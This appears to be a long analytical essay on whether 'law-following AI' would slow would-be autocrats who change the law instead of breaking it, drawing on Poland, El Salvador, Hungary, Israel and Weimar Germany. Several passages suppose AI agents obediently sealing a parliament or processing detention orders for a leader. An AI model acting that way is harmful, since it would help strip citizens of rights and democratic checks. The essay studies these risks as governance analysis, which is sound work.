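*Law-Following AI* quotes other writers' claim that any new American law needs "a supermajority of the people's representatives" and therefore reflects "widespread social consensus". If this were true in general, it would largely answer the objection about legalization.

The claim is too strong even for the United States. In July 2025 Congress passed a huge tax and spending law by 218 votes to 214 in the House, and the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but that is a Senate rule that a simple majority can get around, as senators had already done for judges and other appointments. The claim holds up better as a point about veto players. To pass laws alone, a party has to win the House, the Senate and the presidency, which have different electorates, though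 American parties do this fairly often.

Most countries have fewer obstacles. According to *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, only about a third of countries have two chambers. With one chamber and a disciplined majority party, a prime minister may be able to pass an ordinary law without anyone outside the party.

A two-thirds requirement is supposed to stop one party from changing the law alone, but sometimes it doesn't. Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, explains that Hungary's two-thirds rule for certain important laws was meant to force parties to compromise, but that majorities of this size have become normal there. In December 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW, one such majority voted to strengthen the position of the president, Tamás Sulyok. A rival party then won two thirds of the seats in the spring 2026 election, and the new government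 proposed an amendment removing him. Human Rights Watch objected in *Hungary Rushed Constitutional Changes Undermine Rule of Law* (2026) that the public had five days to comment on it. The Warsaw research institute OSW reports that parliament adopted the amendment on 13 July. The new majority said it was dismantling an autocratic system, but the rule lets any party with enough seats act just as quickly, whatever its aims.

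Emergency powers are a bigger problem for the claim, because a leader who uses them may not need a new law. Under the US National Emergencies Act, the president alone can declare an emergency, which unlocks powers that Congress wrote into more than a hundred other provisions. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents need two thirds of both houses. In 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. Congress voted twice to end it, but he vetoed both resolutions and neither veto was overridden.

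India's emergency began even more abruptly. Late on 25 June 1975, the president signed a proclamation at Indira Gandhi's request. Police were arresting opposition leaders before dawn, and the cabinet approved the proclamation only later that morning. No legislator had to vote that night, and a preventive detention law had been in force since 1971. Law-following agents processing the detention orders would have found that this law authorized many of them.

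Emergency powers usually have limits, as martial law did in South Korea, and law-following agents would hold a leader to those limits better than henchmen would. But this protection may not include the delay of passing a new law, since an earlier legislature may have passed the necessary one decades ago.

### Legislators in place of soldiers

If AI agents do the work of the security forces and the bureaucracy, and the leader seeks power by lawful means, the main people who can still refuse are legislators. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, whereas passing a law without any opposition votes takes only 218 representatives, 50 senators, the vice president and the president.

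The number of votes required matters less than whether the people who go along with the leader risk prosecution. Fear of prosecution helps restrain soldiers and officials but not legislators, because most democracies protect members of parliament from prosecution for how they vote. Without that protection, a government could jail its opponents. Under these rules, a legislator can vote to legalize the detention of dissidents without breaking the law, although a police officer who detained them before the law changed would have broken it.

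Party leaders can also control legislators more easily than a general can control an army. Legislators vote in public, and there are few enough of them for a party to know who is wavering. In many countries the leadership decides who may stand for the party at the next election. Legislators have to vote yes, vote no or conspicuously stay away, while a soldier who doesn't want to fire on a crowd can move slowly or pretend not to have understood the order, as several South Korean officers apparently did.

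One legislator's refusal matters only if the vote is close, unlike a single soldier's hesitation, which can delay an operation. The party that governed Poland from 2015 had 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, so five defectors could defeat a bill if everyone attended. El Salvador's governing party and its allies had 57 of 60 seats in 2025 and could lose twelve votes and still have three quarters of the chamber.

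Legislators have some advantages over soldiers as a check on a leader. A leader can dismiss an officer overnight but usually must wait for an election to remove a member of parliament. A president or an upper house with a separate electorate can be even more independent. In July 2017, after large protests, Poland's president vetoed two of his own party's three bills on the courts, though he signed revised versions of both that December.

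According to Democracy Without Borders, an international campaign group, the latest report from V-Dem, a research project that scores democracies, found that constraints by the legislature were the worst affected part of American democracy and at their lowest level in over a century. If that is right, the legislature is a weaker substitute for reluctant soldiers now than it would have been a few decades ago.

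O'Keefe and colleagues list law-following AI with court injunctions, oaths of office and multiple veto points as a tool for preventing lawless government action in advance. It adds a check when a leader gives an illegal order. But if the leader tries to change the law first, it can only make the leader go through the other checks, so its value then depends on whether legislators and judges are still willing to say no.

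### Poland, 2015 to 2023

Poland's Law and Justice party had the votes to pass ordinary laws but not to amend the constitution, because its 235 seats left it 72 short of two thirds. It also controlled the Senate, and the president, Andrzej Duda, came from the party. The main obstacle was the Constitutional Tribunal, which could strike down the party's laws and which the constitution protected.

In October 2015, shortly before its majority lost the election, the previous parliament chose five new judges for the Tribunal. Two were for seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament met. Duda refused to swear in any of the five. On 2 December the new parliament elected five other judges, and Duda swore in four of them overnight. The Tribunal ruled on 3 December that the previous parliament had validly filled three of the five seats.

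Later that month parliament passed a law that required 13 of the 15 judges to sit in the most important cases, a number the Tribunal could not reach without the disputed judges. On 9 March 2016 the Tribunal struck that law down. The constitution requires the Tribunal's rulings to be published immediately, and they take effect on publication. Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish this one, arguing that it was invalid because too few judges had sat. It did not appear in the official journal until June 2018. By then, judges chosen by the governing party had controlled the Tribunal for more than a year.

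This is a good case for defenders, because the government lacked votes and so resorted to steps that a law-following agent might refuse. An agent in charge of the official journal would have had strong grounds to reject an order to withhold the ruling. Agents assigning cases at the Tribunal might have refused to give any to judges whose seats, according to the Tribunal, already belonged to someone else.

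But the AI's refusal would have done little to hinder the government. Withholding a ruling takes a prime minister and perhaps one or two officials, so she could easily have taken the job away from the AI and relied on loyal people instead. Law-following AI is a much greater obstacle to an illegal step that needs thousands of people.

The legal grounds for refusal also weakened over time. The government had only a weak legal argument, but once it controlled the Tribunal, an agent that followed the country's highest constitutional court would have had to accept that argument. An agent that also followed European law would have had stronger grounds to refuse. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a Tribunal panel that included one of the disputed judges was not a lawful court.

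In its eight years in office, Law and Justice never gained the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution. It lost the Senate in 2019 and its majority in the lower house in October 2023. Many things contributed to the defeat, but the party had to contest the election under a constitution it had not been able to rewrite in its own favour.

### El Salvador, 2021 to 2025

El Salvador's constitution seemed to protect presidential term limits about as well as a text can. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, counts six provisions against re-election. One took away the citizenship rights of anyone who promoted re-election, and another banned amendments to the rules on presidential alternation. Any other amendment needed the approval of two successive assemblies.

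President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won a two-thirds majority in early 2021. On its first day, 1 May, the new assembly removed all the judges of the Constitutional Chamber, the part of the Supreme Court that interprets the constitution, and appointed replacements. According to Olmedo, it gave the judges no hearing and ignored the constitution's procedure for selecting new ones. Four months later the new judges ruled that a president could serve consecutive terms, on the theory that the ban applied to the previous president, not the sitting one. Bukele ran again and began his second term in June 2024.

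The ruling did not allow him a third term in a row, so his party set out to change the rule for amending the constitution. That rule required two successive assemblies to approve an amendment, and it was meant to give voters a say through the election between the two votes. The party followed it. The outgoing assembly voted on 29 April 2024 to let a single assembly amend the constitution, and its successor ratified the change on 29 January 2025. But the election had taken place in February 2024, almost three months before the first vote, so voters had no say on the change.

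After that, little delay remained. On 31 July 2025 the assembly adopted and ratified an amendment that permits unlimited re-election, lengthens the presidential term from five years to six and abolishes the second round of presidential elections. The process took three hours and 47 minutes, and the vote was 57 to 3. Confidencial's *El Salvador Approves Indefinite Presidential Re-Election, Backed by Bukele-Controlled Legislature* (2025) reports that the assembly waived its normal procedure and did not study the proposal first. Publication did not delay ratification either, because the party used certificates from the official gazette to hold both votes on the same day, according to El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025). Amnesty International's *El Salvador constitutional reform without consultation put human rights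 at risk* (2025) notes that ending the two-assembly rule had greatly reduced the time for public engagement.

A law-following agent might have objected at two points. The appointments of May 2021 did not follow the constitution's procedure, so an agent that handled the court's payroll, security or case files could have declined to recognize the new judges. The July 2025 amendment was also legally doubtful, because the assembly had kept the ban on changing the re-election rules when it made other amendments easier. Olmedo argues that it violates that ban.

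But by 2025, the new judges had spent four years in control of the only domestic court that could say so. An agent that predicted how the court would rule would have gone along with the amendment, while one that asked how honest judges would rule, as Davidson suggests, might still have refused. The best opportunity to refuse came on the first day, in the few hours when the old judges were being replaced, because each step after that made the next one easier to present as lawful.

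### How much a delay is worth

Suppose that opponents have the same small chance, λ, of stopping a takeover on any given day. The chance that it survives one day is 1 − λ, and the chance that it survives T days is (1 − λ) multiplied by itself T times, which is close to e^(−λT) when λ is small. So the chance that opponents stop it within T days is

1 − e^(−λT)

With an invented λ of 0.5 percent a day, a takeover that lasts 52 days has about a 23 percent chance of being stopped, and one that lasts 600 days has about a 95 percent chance. The two periods come from real cases. Hitler became chancellor 52 days before the vote of March 1933 that let his government make laws without parliament, and Hungary's governing party took roughly 600 days after the 2010 election to bring a new constitution into force. A defender would care about delay because even a small daily chance of stopping a takeover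 adds up.

The weak point is the assumption that λ stays the same. A leader who takes over the courts or jails the opposition's best organizers makes the next day's resistance less likely to succeed. If λ starts at 0.5 percent and halves every 100 days, the chance of stopping the takeover is about 20 percent after 52 days and 51 percent after 600, and it hardly rises after that. In that case, early delay is worth far more than late delay, and the order in which a leader changes the law, such as Bukele's party replacing the judges first, matters as much as the total time.

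Poland and El Salvador also suggest that 0.5 percent is much too high for an ordinary day. At that rate, a government would have had about one chance in two million of lasting as long as Law and Justice did, and about one in 2,300 of lasting from the removal of the Salvadoran judges to the July 2025 amendment. Olmedo cites figures that help explain why Bukele met so little resistance. Sixty-seven percent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in him, and 58 percent thought it likely that they could suffer for criticizing him or the government.

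In Poland the chance of stopping the government was probably small on most days and much larger on election days. If so, delay helps most when it lasts until a fair election. The Greek rule guarantees an election between the two votes, but the Salvadoran rule did not, because an outgoing assembly could hold the first vote after its successor had already been elected.

*Disruption or Erosion?* uses V-Dem's historical data to compare declines in democracy that end within five years with longer ones, and finds that the two kinds progress in significantly different ways. It treats the Latin American military coups of the 1970s as typical of the short kind, and Hungary under Viktor Orbán and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez as typical of the long kind. The cutoff is five years because that is longer than the usual time between elections. So if law-following AI forced a would-be coup leader to change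 the law gradually instead, opponents would often get at least one election in which to respond.

The data can't show that legal hurdles cause the delay. A leader with a large majority may take years because nobody is pressing for faster change, as Bukele arguably did. The data also don't give a simple success rate for takeovers. Our World in Data (2026) reports that about 32 percent of the 680 episodes V-Dem recorded between 1900 and 2019 led to a change of regime. But the 680 episodes include moves towards democracy as well as away from it, and many could not have changed the regime because they took place in democracies becoming more democratic or autocracies becoming harsher.

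Opponents who fail to stop a takeover in time may still be able to reverse it. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) trace cases back to 1900 of what they call democratic turnarounds, in which a decline in democracy is closely followed by a recovery. The formula omits this possibility because it treats a takeover as finished on day T. If a leader has changed the law but still faces real elections, as Law and Justice did, day T may not have come yet.

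## Whether lawmaking gives the public a warning it can act on

A leader who has to legalize a takeover gives opponents a warning through a public, dated bill. But the warning helps only if the people who read the bill recognize it as part of a takeover and enough of them act at the same time.

### Resisting alone and resisting together

Acting together is hard even when everyone agrees about the threat. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Its model has a ruler and two social groups, neither of which can stop the ruler without the other.

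A small example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A leader is about to take away rights worth 4 to each of two groups, and a group loses 1 by resisting. If both groups resist, the leader fails and each loses only 1. A group that resists alone also loses its rights, so it loses 5 in total.

| | B resists | B stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −5, B: −4 |
| A stays quiet | A: −4, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

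Each group does best by matching the other, so joint resistance and joint silence are both stable. If A thinks B will resist with probability p, resisting is worth −1 − 4(1 − p) to A on average, and staying quiet is worth −4. Resisting is better when p is above one quarter. More generally, p must exceed the cost of resisting divided by the loss.

The outcome therefore depends on what each group expects of the other, and a well-known rule can create that expectation. If everyone knows that the constitution forbids the president to close parliament, and the president closes it, A has good reason to think that B is equally alarmed. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) places the 1997 model in a family of theories in which people use law to judge which of several stable outcomes to expect. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast,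 2015) argues that a constitution needs such "focal points" to survive and must also lower the stakes of politics.

A leader can make coordination harder by attacking one group at a time. If only group A stands to lose its rights, group B is better off in the short run staying quiet. In Weingast's model, the groups can still protect each other, because they face the ruler repeatedly and B may need A's help next time. To do so, they have to agree on what counts as a violation.

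A bill and a breach of the law are both public, but a bill that changes a rule by the proper procedure breaks no rule. Opponents can all read the bill, but they still have to guess whether the others think it is worth a general strike.

### A date that everyone knows

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) extends Weingast's argument to a large population. In its model, a ruler divides up the country's resources each period, and citizens can remove the ruler only if enough of them protest, which is costly. If each citizen sees only how the ruler has treated him personally, and small protests go unnoticed, the only stable outcome is that the ruler keeps everything, because citizens may all be angry without any of them knowing that it is time to act.

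Elections solve this because they happen at known times. If the ruler suspends one, everybody finds out at once and knows that everybody else has found out. People also learn from the result how many others are dissatisfied.

Fearon's model also accounts for the harm from false alarms. Suppose good government produces good times with probability α, and bad luck prevents them otherwise. Citizens who can't vote, and who can't tell bad luck from theft, have to rebel whenever times are bad, or the ruler will steal. If each rebellion does c in harm, the needless ones do c(1 − α) per period on average. Elections avoid that harm. The voters tell the ruler to leave, and the ruler goes because refusing would bring on the rebellion.

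This gives some support to the case for law-following AI. A law-following agent should refuse an order to cancel an election without legal authority, and a leader who tried to legalize the cancellation first would have to announce it. The version Fearon published in 2011 refers to "known rules" as well as the electoral calendar, so other clear rules might work the same way.

But leaders seldom need to cancel elections. Fearon calls subtle fraud and control of the media the "potential Achilles' Heel" of his solution, and he observes that elected rulers commonly undermine democracy in steps each too small to signal that rebellion is called for. In the payoff example, a leader could impose the loss of 4 as eight losses of one half. Resisting any one step would still lower a group's payoff by 1, so neither group would resist it even if certain that the other would join in. They would resist only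 if they recognized the first step as the start of all eight.

### How legal form hides a takeover

*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol 2015) describes how leaders choose steps that are hard to recognize as authoritarian. They sue journalists for libel where earlier leaders would have jailed them, and they prosecute opponents for real tax offences that they overlook in their friends. They change electoral rules in the name of preventing fraud. All these laws exist in healthy democracies too, so an observer who sees one used has to work out whether the government is abusing it.

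Precedents from abroad make it harder for the public to recognize a new law as a warning. Erdoğan's government said that its 2010 changes to Turkey's Constitutional Court brought the country closer to democracies such as Germany. Viktor Orbán defended his media law by claiming that every passage matched the law of some other EU country. Foreign governments hesitate to criticize a law that resembles their own, and international organizations hesitate to criticize one that they recommended. Varol points out that Hungary still scored ten out of ten for democracy in 2013 in Polity, a widely used data set.

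Publishing a law also doesn't reveal how the government will use it. The public can read a bill that gives tax inspectors wider powers, but officials decide later, and usually in private, whom to inspect. Varol notes that even in the United States, where defendants can claim that prosecutors singled them out, such claims almost never succeed. A law-following agent might refuse an order to audit only the president's critics, but it would have much less reason to refuse a list of their names with a plausible tax query beside each one.

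Varol thinks the legal method is less efficient for the leader. Closing a charity outright is quicker than burying it in regulation, and imprisoning a journalist silences others faster than a long libel case does. Leaders accept the inefficiency because open repression splits their supporters and brings crowds into the streets. This supports the defenders' claim that the lawful route burdens the leader. But in return the leader faces a weaker public response, and the defenders were counting on a strong one.

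His evidence consists of examples, so it can't show how often legal form deceives people or for how long. Other research reaches similar conclusions. Haggard (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, concludes from sixteen cases that gradual abuses "divide and disorient oppositions". Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that people whose job is to defend democracy are ready for coups and flagrant violations, but often disagree about whether something done in legal form is a threat.

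### Reformer or autocrat

Some governments reform the courts without intending to violate the rule of law. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models the problem this creates for citizens. A government carries out a reform that could later let it violate the rule of law, and citizens must decide, without knowing its intentions, whether to replace it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter whether a leader acts by changing the law or by breaking it. Suppose that one leader in ten is a would-be autocrat, and that voters will remove a leader once they think the chance of this is above 20 percent. Every would-be autocrat wants to change how judges are chosen, but so do half of the honest leaders, because the courts are slow. When a leader makes the change, the chance that the leader is a would-be autocrat rises from 10 percent to about 18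 percent, so voters keep the leader. Now suppose the leader openly defies a court order, which every would-be autocrat would do but only one honest leader in a hundred would. The chance rises from 10 percent to about 92 percent, and voters remove the leader.

Evidence from lawful steps can add up. If a second reform is as common among honest leaders as the first, and their reasons for the two are unrelated, the chance that the leader is seeking autocratic power is about 31 percent after both, and the voters would act. This is the defenders' strongest argument about warning, since a leader who has to pass ten laws gives the public ten pieces of evidence. But the first laws will probably be ones that make the leader harder to remove, as they were under Bukele's party in El Salvador. Critics who wait until they are sure may speak up too late, and while they wait, most early warnings come from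 the leader's usual enemies, whom other voters have learned to ignore.

People sometimes fail to act even when they understand the threat. In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2023) study how a series of steps can end in catastrophe without the people who will suffer from it reacting in time. In their model, democracy is safe when citizens find the opposition neither very attractive nor very unattractive. If the opposition is very attractive, the incumbent expects to lose a fair election and has the most to gain from preventing one. If it is very unattractive, citizens may knowingly accept the erosion of democracy to keep it out of power. A published bill does little good in that case, because voters already understand what is happening.

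### A quieter alarm

This creates a difficulty for the defenders' reply. No author seems to have worked it out in full, so the argument here is a reconstruction. Weingast's and Fearon's models suggest that an open breach of a known rule gives the public its best warning. Law-following AI makes such a breach harder to carry out, so a leader who can change the law will tend to avoid breaches, and opponents will get a longer warning that is harder to interpret. In the delay formula, the takeover lasts more days, but the chance of stopping it on any one day may be lower.

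An AI's refusal to follow illegal orders can't make the easiest route to takeover any easier, because it only removes an option. But it could help a leader who would otherwise have chosen a harder route. With an obedient AI, such a leader might be tempted into an open coup and provoke resistance in a country that would have tolerated the same programme if it were passed as ten statutes.

A takeover through lawmaking gives the public a less obvious warning than an open one, but this drawback is probably small. Yoon's declaration of martial law was an obvious warning, but obedient AI agents could have sealed the National Assembly before anyone responded. A less obvious warning is usually better if it gives people months to act rather than minutes. Varol also considers stealth less insidious than open repression, and thinks it can sometimes create conditions in which democracy recovers. After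 a lawful takeover, the public may still have some newspapers and some kind of election.

An AI agent's refusal to arrest an opposition leader could alarm the public if people outside the government heard about it, because it would be evidence of the ruler's intent, which no bill provides. But the ruler has every reason to keep the refusal secret and use lawful means instead, and a duty only to follow the law doesn't require the agent to tell anyone.

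### What voters do when they notice

Even a clear warning does not help if the people who receive it would rather keep the leader. Graham and Svolik's *Democracy in America?* (2020) tested this with a nationally representative survey experiment. About 1,700 Americans chose repeatedly between two hypothetical candidates for a state legislature, each described by party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also supported undemocratic actions, such as ignoring rulings by judges from the other party, closing polling stations in areas that support that party or prosecuting journalists who won't reveal their sources.

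Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 12 percent of the vote on average. They lost only about 3.5 percent in pairings that resembled real elections, where the two candidates belonged to different parties and held their parties' usual views. Only about 13 percent of respondents would vote for the other party's candidate because their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position.

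Graham and Svolik also studied a special election for Congress in Montana in May 2017. On the evening before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, attacked a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Voters punished Gianforte mainly in politically moderate precincts, and he won. He had committed the crime openly and it was recorded, so voters don't always respond to a flagrant breach either.

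In a 2020 Yale press release, *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles*, Svolik said that if so few voters punish undemocratic behaviour in such an old democracy, nobody should be surprised when voters fail to stop autocrats in younger ones. That may be too gloomy, because a loss of 3.5 percent would have changed the result of several recent American presidential elections, so the threat of one could deter a leader who expects a close race. But respondents in the experiment were told plainly what each candidate wanted to do. Outside a survey, people have to find out for themselves, often from a source that supports the candidate.

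Later research confirms the partisan bias but disagrees about what causes it. Suthan Krishnarajan found in 2023 that people tend to see undemocratic behaviour as democratic when they like the policy it serves. If he is right, many voters are not knowingly trading democracy for policy, and a warning fails because they don't see the behaviour as undemocratic. *The Subversion Dilemma* emphasizes fear more. In a survey of 1,973 people, the American partisans most afraid that the other party would subvert democracy were also the most willing to subvert it themselves. When the researchers reduced those fears, which were often exaggerated, people became more committed to democratic norms. A public fight over a court bill could easily have the opposite effect, because each side would hear that the other is plotting to end democracy.

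The public's reaction also depends on what the leader attacks. *Democracy I Like* reports that German and Polish respondents punished attacks on elections and on liberal institutions, such as checks on the government, more than attacks on majority rule. In Poland, people dissatisfied with their democracy were the most willing to punish the government. These findings suggest that voters can object to an attack on the courts even when a majority supports the attack.

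Leaders may also gain less from presenting subversion as pro-democratic than Varol's account implies. In experiments with 5,008 people in the United States and Poland, respondents were again more tolerant of subversion by their own party, but a pro-democratic justification hardly increased their support. In Poland it raised support slightly among the party's own voters, and only after the researchers made sure they had paid attention to it. Party loyalty seems to be a bigger obstacle than these justifications to a warning the public can act on.

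### Israel's judicial overhaul

A bill can set off mass resistance before it becomes law, as happened in Israel. On 4 January 2023, six days after the new government took office, Justice Minister Yariv Levin announced a plan to remake the courts. It would have given the governing coalition control over the selection of judges and let a bare majority of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, override Supreme Court rulings that struck down laws. It would also have barred courts from overturning government decisions as unreasonable.

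The plan faced few formal obstacles. Israel has no single written constitution, and a simple majority can change most of the Basic Laws that serve as one. The coalition held 64 of the 120 seats in a single-chamber parliament, so it could have passed the plan within weeks.

Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Tel Aviv that month, and the crowds returned every Saturday and grew. In early March, 37 of the 40 reserve pilots in one air force squadron said they would skip a day of training in protest. On 25 March Defence Minister Yoav Gallant called for a halt to the legislation, and the next evening Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced Gallant's dismissal. Crowds blocked Tel Aviv's main highway that night. On 27 March the largest trade union federation called a general strike, and planes stopped taking off from the main airport. By evening Netanyahu had paused the legislation, and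 he later kept Gallant in his post.

Talks on a compromise failed. On 24 July the coalition passed one part of the plan, an amendment that stopped the courts from reviewing whether decisions by the cabinet and its ministers were reasonable. The vote was 64 to 0 because the opposition walked out. On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court struck the amendment down by eight votes to seven, and twelve of the fifteen judges held that the court could review Basic Laws at least in extreme cases.

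In March 2025, with Israel at war in Gaza, the Knesset passed a law on the selection of judges by 67 votes to 1, again without the opposition. The law replaced the bar association's two representatives on the selection committee with one lawyer chosen by the coalition and one chosen by the opposition, and it took away the sitting judges' power to block appointments to the Supreme Court. It was milder than the 2023 version and would take effect only after the next election. There were protests, but nothing on the scale of the March 2023 strike.

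Two things helped the public act on the first warning. Levin announced the parts together, so opponents could react to the whole plan and didn't have to argue about where a single bill might lead. In the payoff example, this amounts to combining the small losses into one large one. Gallant's dismissal then gave people who were already angry an obvious night to protest. When the coalition later brought the parts back one at a time, it had more success in parliament. Fearon's account of small steps would predict this, but the war also changed what Israelis were willing to protest about.

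The government also depended on the protesters' work. Reserve pilots fly far more than the law requires, so they could withdraw much of their service without disobeying an order. Strikers could close the airport. If law-following agents had been flying the aircraft and running the airport instead, they would have had no reason to stop, because the government was pursuing its plan by lawful means. Israelis would have had the same warning but much less power to act on it.

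The delay in Israel came from the protests, a nervous minister and later a court that was still independent. The rules for making law would have let the coalition finish by spring. The public had to create most of its own time to resist, though defenders tend to assume that slow procedures provide it.

### How often declines are reversed

If warnings often worked, many declines in democracy would stop or reverse. V-Dem, which relies on expert ratings, scores each country's electoral democracy from 0 to 1. Its researchers count a total fall of at least 0.1 as an episode of autocratization. If a similar recovery follows closely, they call the fall and recovery together a "U-turn".

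Nord and colleagues found that 52 percent of autocratization episodes between 1900 and 2023 reversed, for a total of 102 "U-turns." In the last thirty years of that period, the share was 73 percent. In about 90 percent of the U-turns, the country regained or surpassed its earlier level of democracy.

These figures are less encouraging for the defenders than they sound. The count includes countries that were never democracies and became somewhat more repressive before easing off, and countries that recovered because a foreign power intervened, as when the Allies liberated occupied democracies in 1945. Nord and colleagues separate such cases from those in which domestic opponents forced the change, and only the cases with domestic opponents are much help in judging whether a public can use a warning. Even for those cases, the count doesn't show what the opponents were responding to. A parliament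 that refused to pass a bill and a crowd that overthrew a dictator ten years later can both be counted as recoveries.

In 2025 Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr argued in the *Journal of Democracy* that nearly 90 percent of the recent U-turns they examined were short-lived, with democracy declining again within a few years. A country can remove a leader but keep the laws, judges and habits that the leader left behind. If they are right, the 73 percent measures how often opponents reverse a decline, even briefly, and a defender who cites it as the chance of stopping a takeover for good overstates it.

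Researchers also dispute the scores themselves. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agrees with Andrew Little and Anne Meng that objective evidence shows much less backsliding than the widespread alarm suggests, and that recent leaders have not entrenched themselves more successfully than earlier ones. Their argument is about declines, but it also applies to U-turns. If experts lower a country's scores in a panic and raise them when the panic passes, the data will show a decline and a recovery where little happened. Researchers at V-Dem have tested for growing pessimism among their experts and say they found little sign of it.

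*Why Democracies Survive* (2022) reaches a hopeful conclusion by a different method. It finds that between 1920 and 2019, democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down. The article attributes this largely to wealth and to competition between parties, which even determined demagogues have found hard to suppress. If that explanation is right, a rich country with a strong opposition would probably survive an attempt at lawful takeover even if it could pass laws quickly, while a poor country under a dominant party might not survive one even if its citizens had early warning.

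## Germany, 1930 to 1934: how fast the law was changed and which steps broke it

Hitler gained the power to make laws without parliament 52 days after becoming chancellor, and he took over the presidency about eighteen months after becoming chancellor. He claimed throughout to be acting legally, and much of what his government did was legal in form. But his supporters broke the law at several points, and some of those breaches reduced the number of votes he needed. How much law-following agents would have slowed him depends on which steps were illegal and whether he could have succeeded without them.

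### Emergency rule before Hitler

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures were needed to restore public order if it was seriously disturbed or in danger. He could call in the army and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and freedom of assembly. The Reichstag, the elected chamber of parliament, could demand that he withdraw a measure, but he could dissolve the Reichstag.

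In July 1930 the Reichstag voted down an emergency budget decree, and President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued a new version of the decree. At the election in September the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. After that the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, had no majority of his own and governed mostly by decree, which the Social Democrats tolerated because they feared something worse.

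Emergency decrees under Article 48 quickly replaced statutes. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, while the president issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932, according to the jurist Schneider (1953) in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*. Many historians count this abuse of Article 48 among the main causes of the republic's collapse, according to Endo (2024) in *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung*.

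The decrees also followed a pattern officials knew well. *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung* (Raithel and Strenge, 2000) traces them to a template the Justice Ministry drafted in 1919, which suspended basic rights, transferred executive power and increased penalties. By 1921, more than a dozen decrees had used the first two elements. An agent that checked a new emergency decree against earlier practice would have found many precedents.

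Hitler's predecessors also left him control of the Prussian police. On 20 July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, home to about three fifths of Germans, and took charge of the state himself. The Social Democrats who had led that government went to court instead of calling a strike. Ninety-seven days after the takeover, the State Court, which heard disputes between the states and the national government, ruled partly for them. Papen could keep running Prussia's administration for the time being, but the ousted ministers kept the right to cast its government's votes in the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states. Law-following agents in the Prussian police would probably have obeyed Papen from the first day, and the ruling would have confirmed that they were right to.

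### The steps in order

The table counts days from Hitler's appointment. The last column is a reconstruction that assumes an agent reads the law in good faith and doesn't simply predict what a frightened court would say.

| Day | Date | Step | Legal basis | Lawful at the time? | Would a law-following agent refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 January 1933 | Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor | The president's ordinary powers | Yes | No |
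| 5 | 4 February | Decree restricting the press and meetings | Article 48 | Yes, by recent practice | No |
| 7 | 6 February | Papen gets Prussia's remaining powers, including its government's Reichsrat votes | Article 48 | No, it contradicted the State Court | Probably |
| 23 | 22 February | The SA, the Nazi militia, becomes auxiliary police in Prussia | Ministerial order | Enrolment arguable, violence unlawful | Only the violence |
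| 28 | 27 February | Order to arrest Communist deputies and officials | Decree of 4 February | Doubtful | Many of the arrests |
| 29 | 28 February | Reichstag Fire Decree | Article 48 | Largely, in form | Only uses beyond its stated purpose |
| 34–38 | 5–9 March | Takeover of the remaining states | Fire Decree | Doubtful, since the SA caused much of the disorder | Perhaps |
| 52 | 23 March | Enabling Act | Constitutional amendment | Disputed | Yes, to keeping deputies out |
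| 60 | 31 March | Communist seats annulled | Enabling Act | Only if the Act was valid | Probably not |
| 165 | 14 July | Ban on all other parties | Enabling Act | Only if the Act was valid and still in force | Probably not |
| 548 | 1 August 1934 | Presidency merged with the chancellorship | Law passed by the cabinet | Disputed, since the Act protected the president's rights | Perhaps |

The Reichstag building caught fire shortly after 9 p.m. on 27 February. According to Raithel and Strenge, Nazi leaders met at the scene until about 11 p.m., then ordered the arrest of all Communist deputies and officials and a ban on the party's newspapers, relying at first on the decree of 4 February. The cabinet discussed a new decree late the next morning and again in the afternoon. By about 7:45 p.m., the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, was going through it with representatives of the states. The arrests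 therefore preceded their new legal basis by less than a day.

The Fire Decree suspended all seven basic rights "until further notice". Arnold Brecht, a senior official who had worked on emergency decrees in the 1920s, later argued that it contained a terrible gap because, unlike earlier decrees, it did not incorporate a 1916 law that required a prisoner to see a judge by the day after arrest and allowed him a lawyer. Raithel and Strenge show that Brecht was partly wrong. The nationwide decree of September 1923 had left out the same safeguards for three months, and a July 1932 decree covering Berlin had also left them out. The Fire Decree's clause suspending basic rights used the same wording as the 1919 template.

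The truly new clause let the national government take over a state's powers if the state failed to keep order. Hindenburg assured the worried prime minister of Bavaria that evening that he intended only a special decree against Communist agitation. Hitler's government took over Bavaria nine days later, and in the days after the 5 March election it did the same in eight other states, including Saxony, Württemberg and Hamburg. SA men marched on public buildings, and the government then cited the disorder as a reason to appoint a commissioner.

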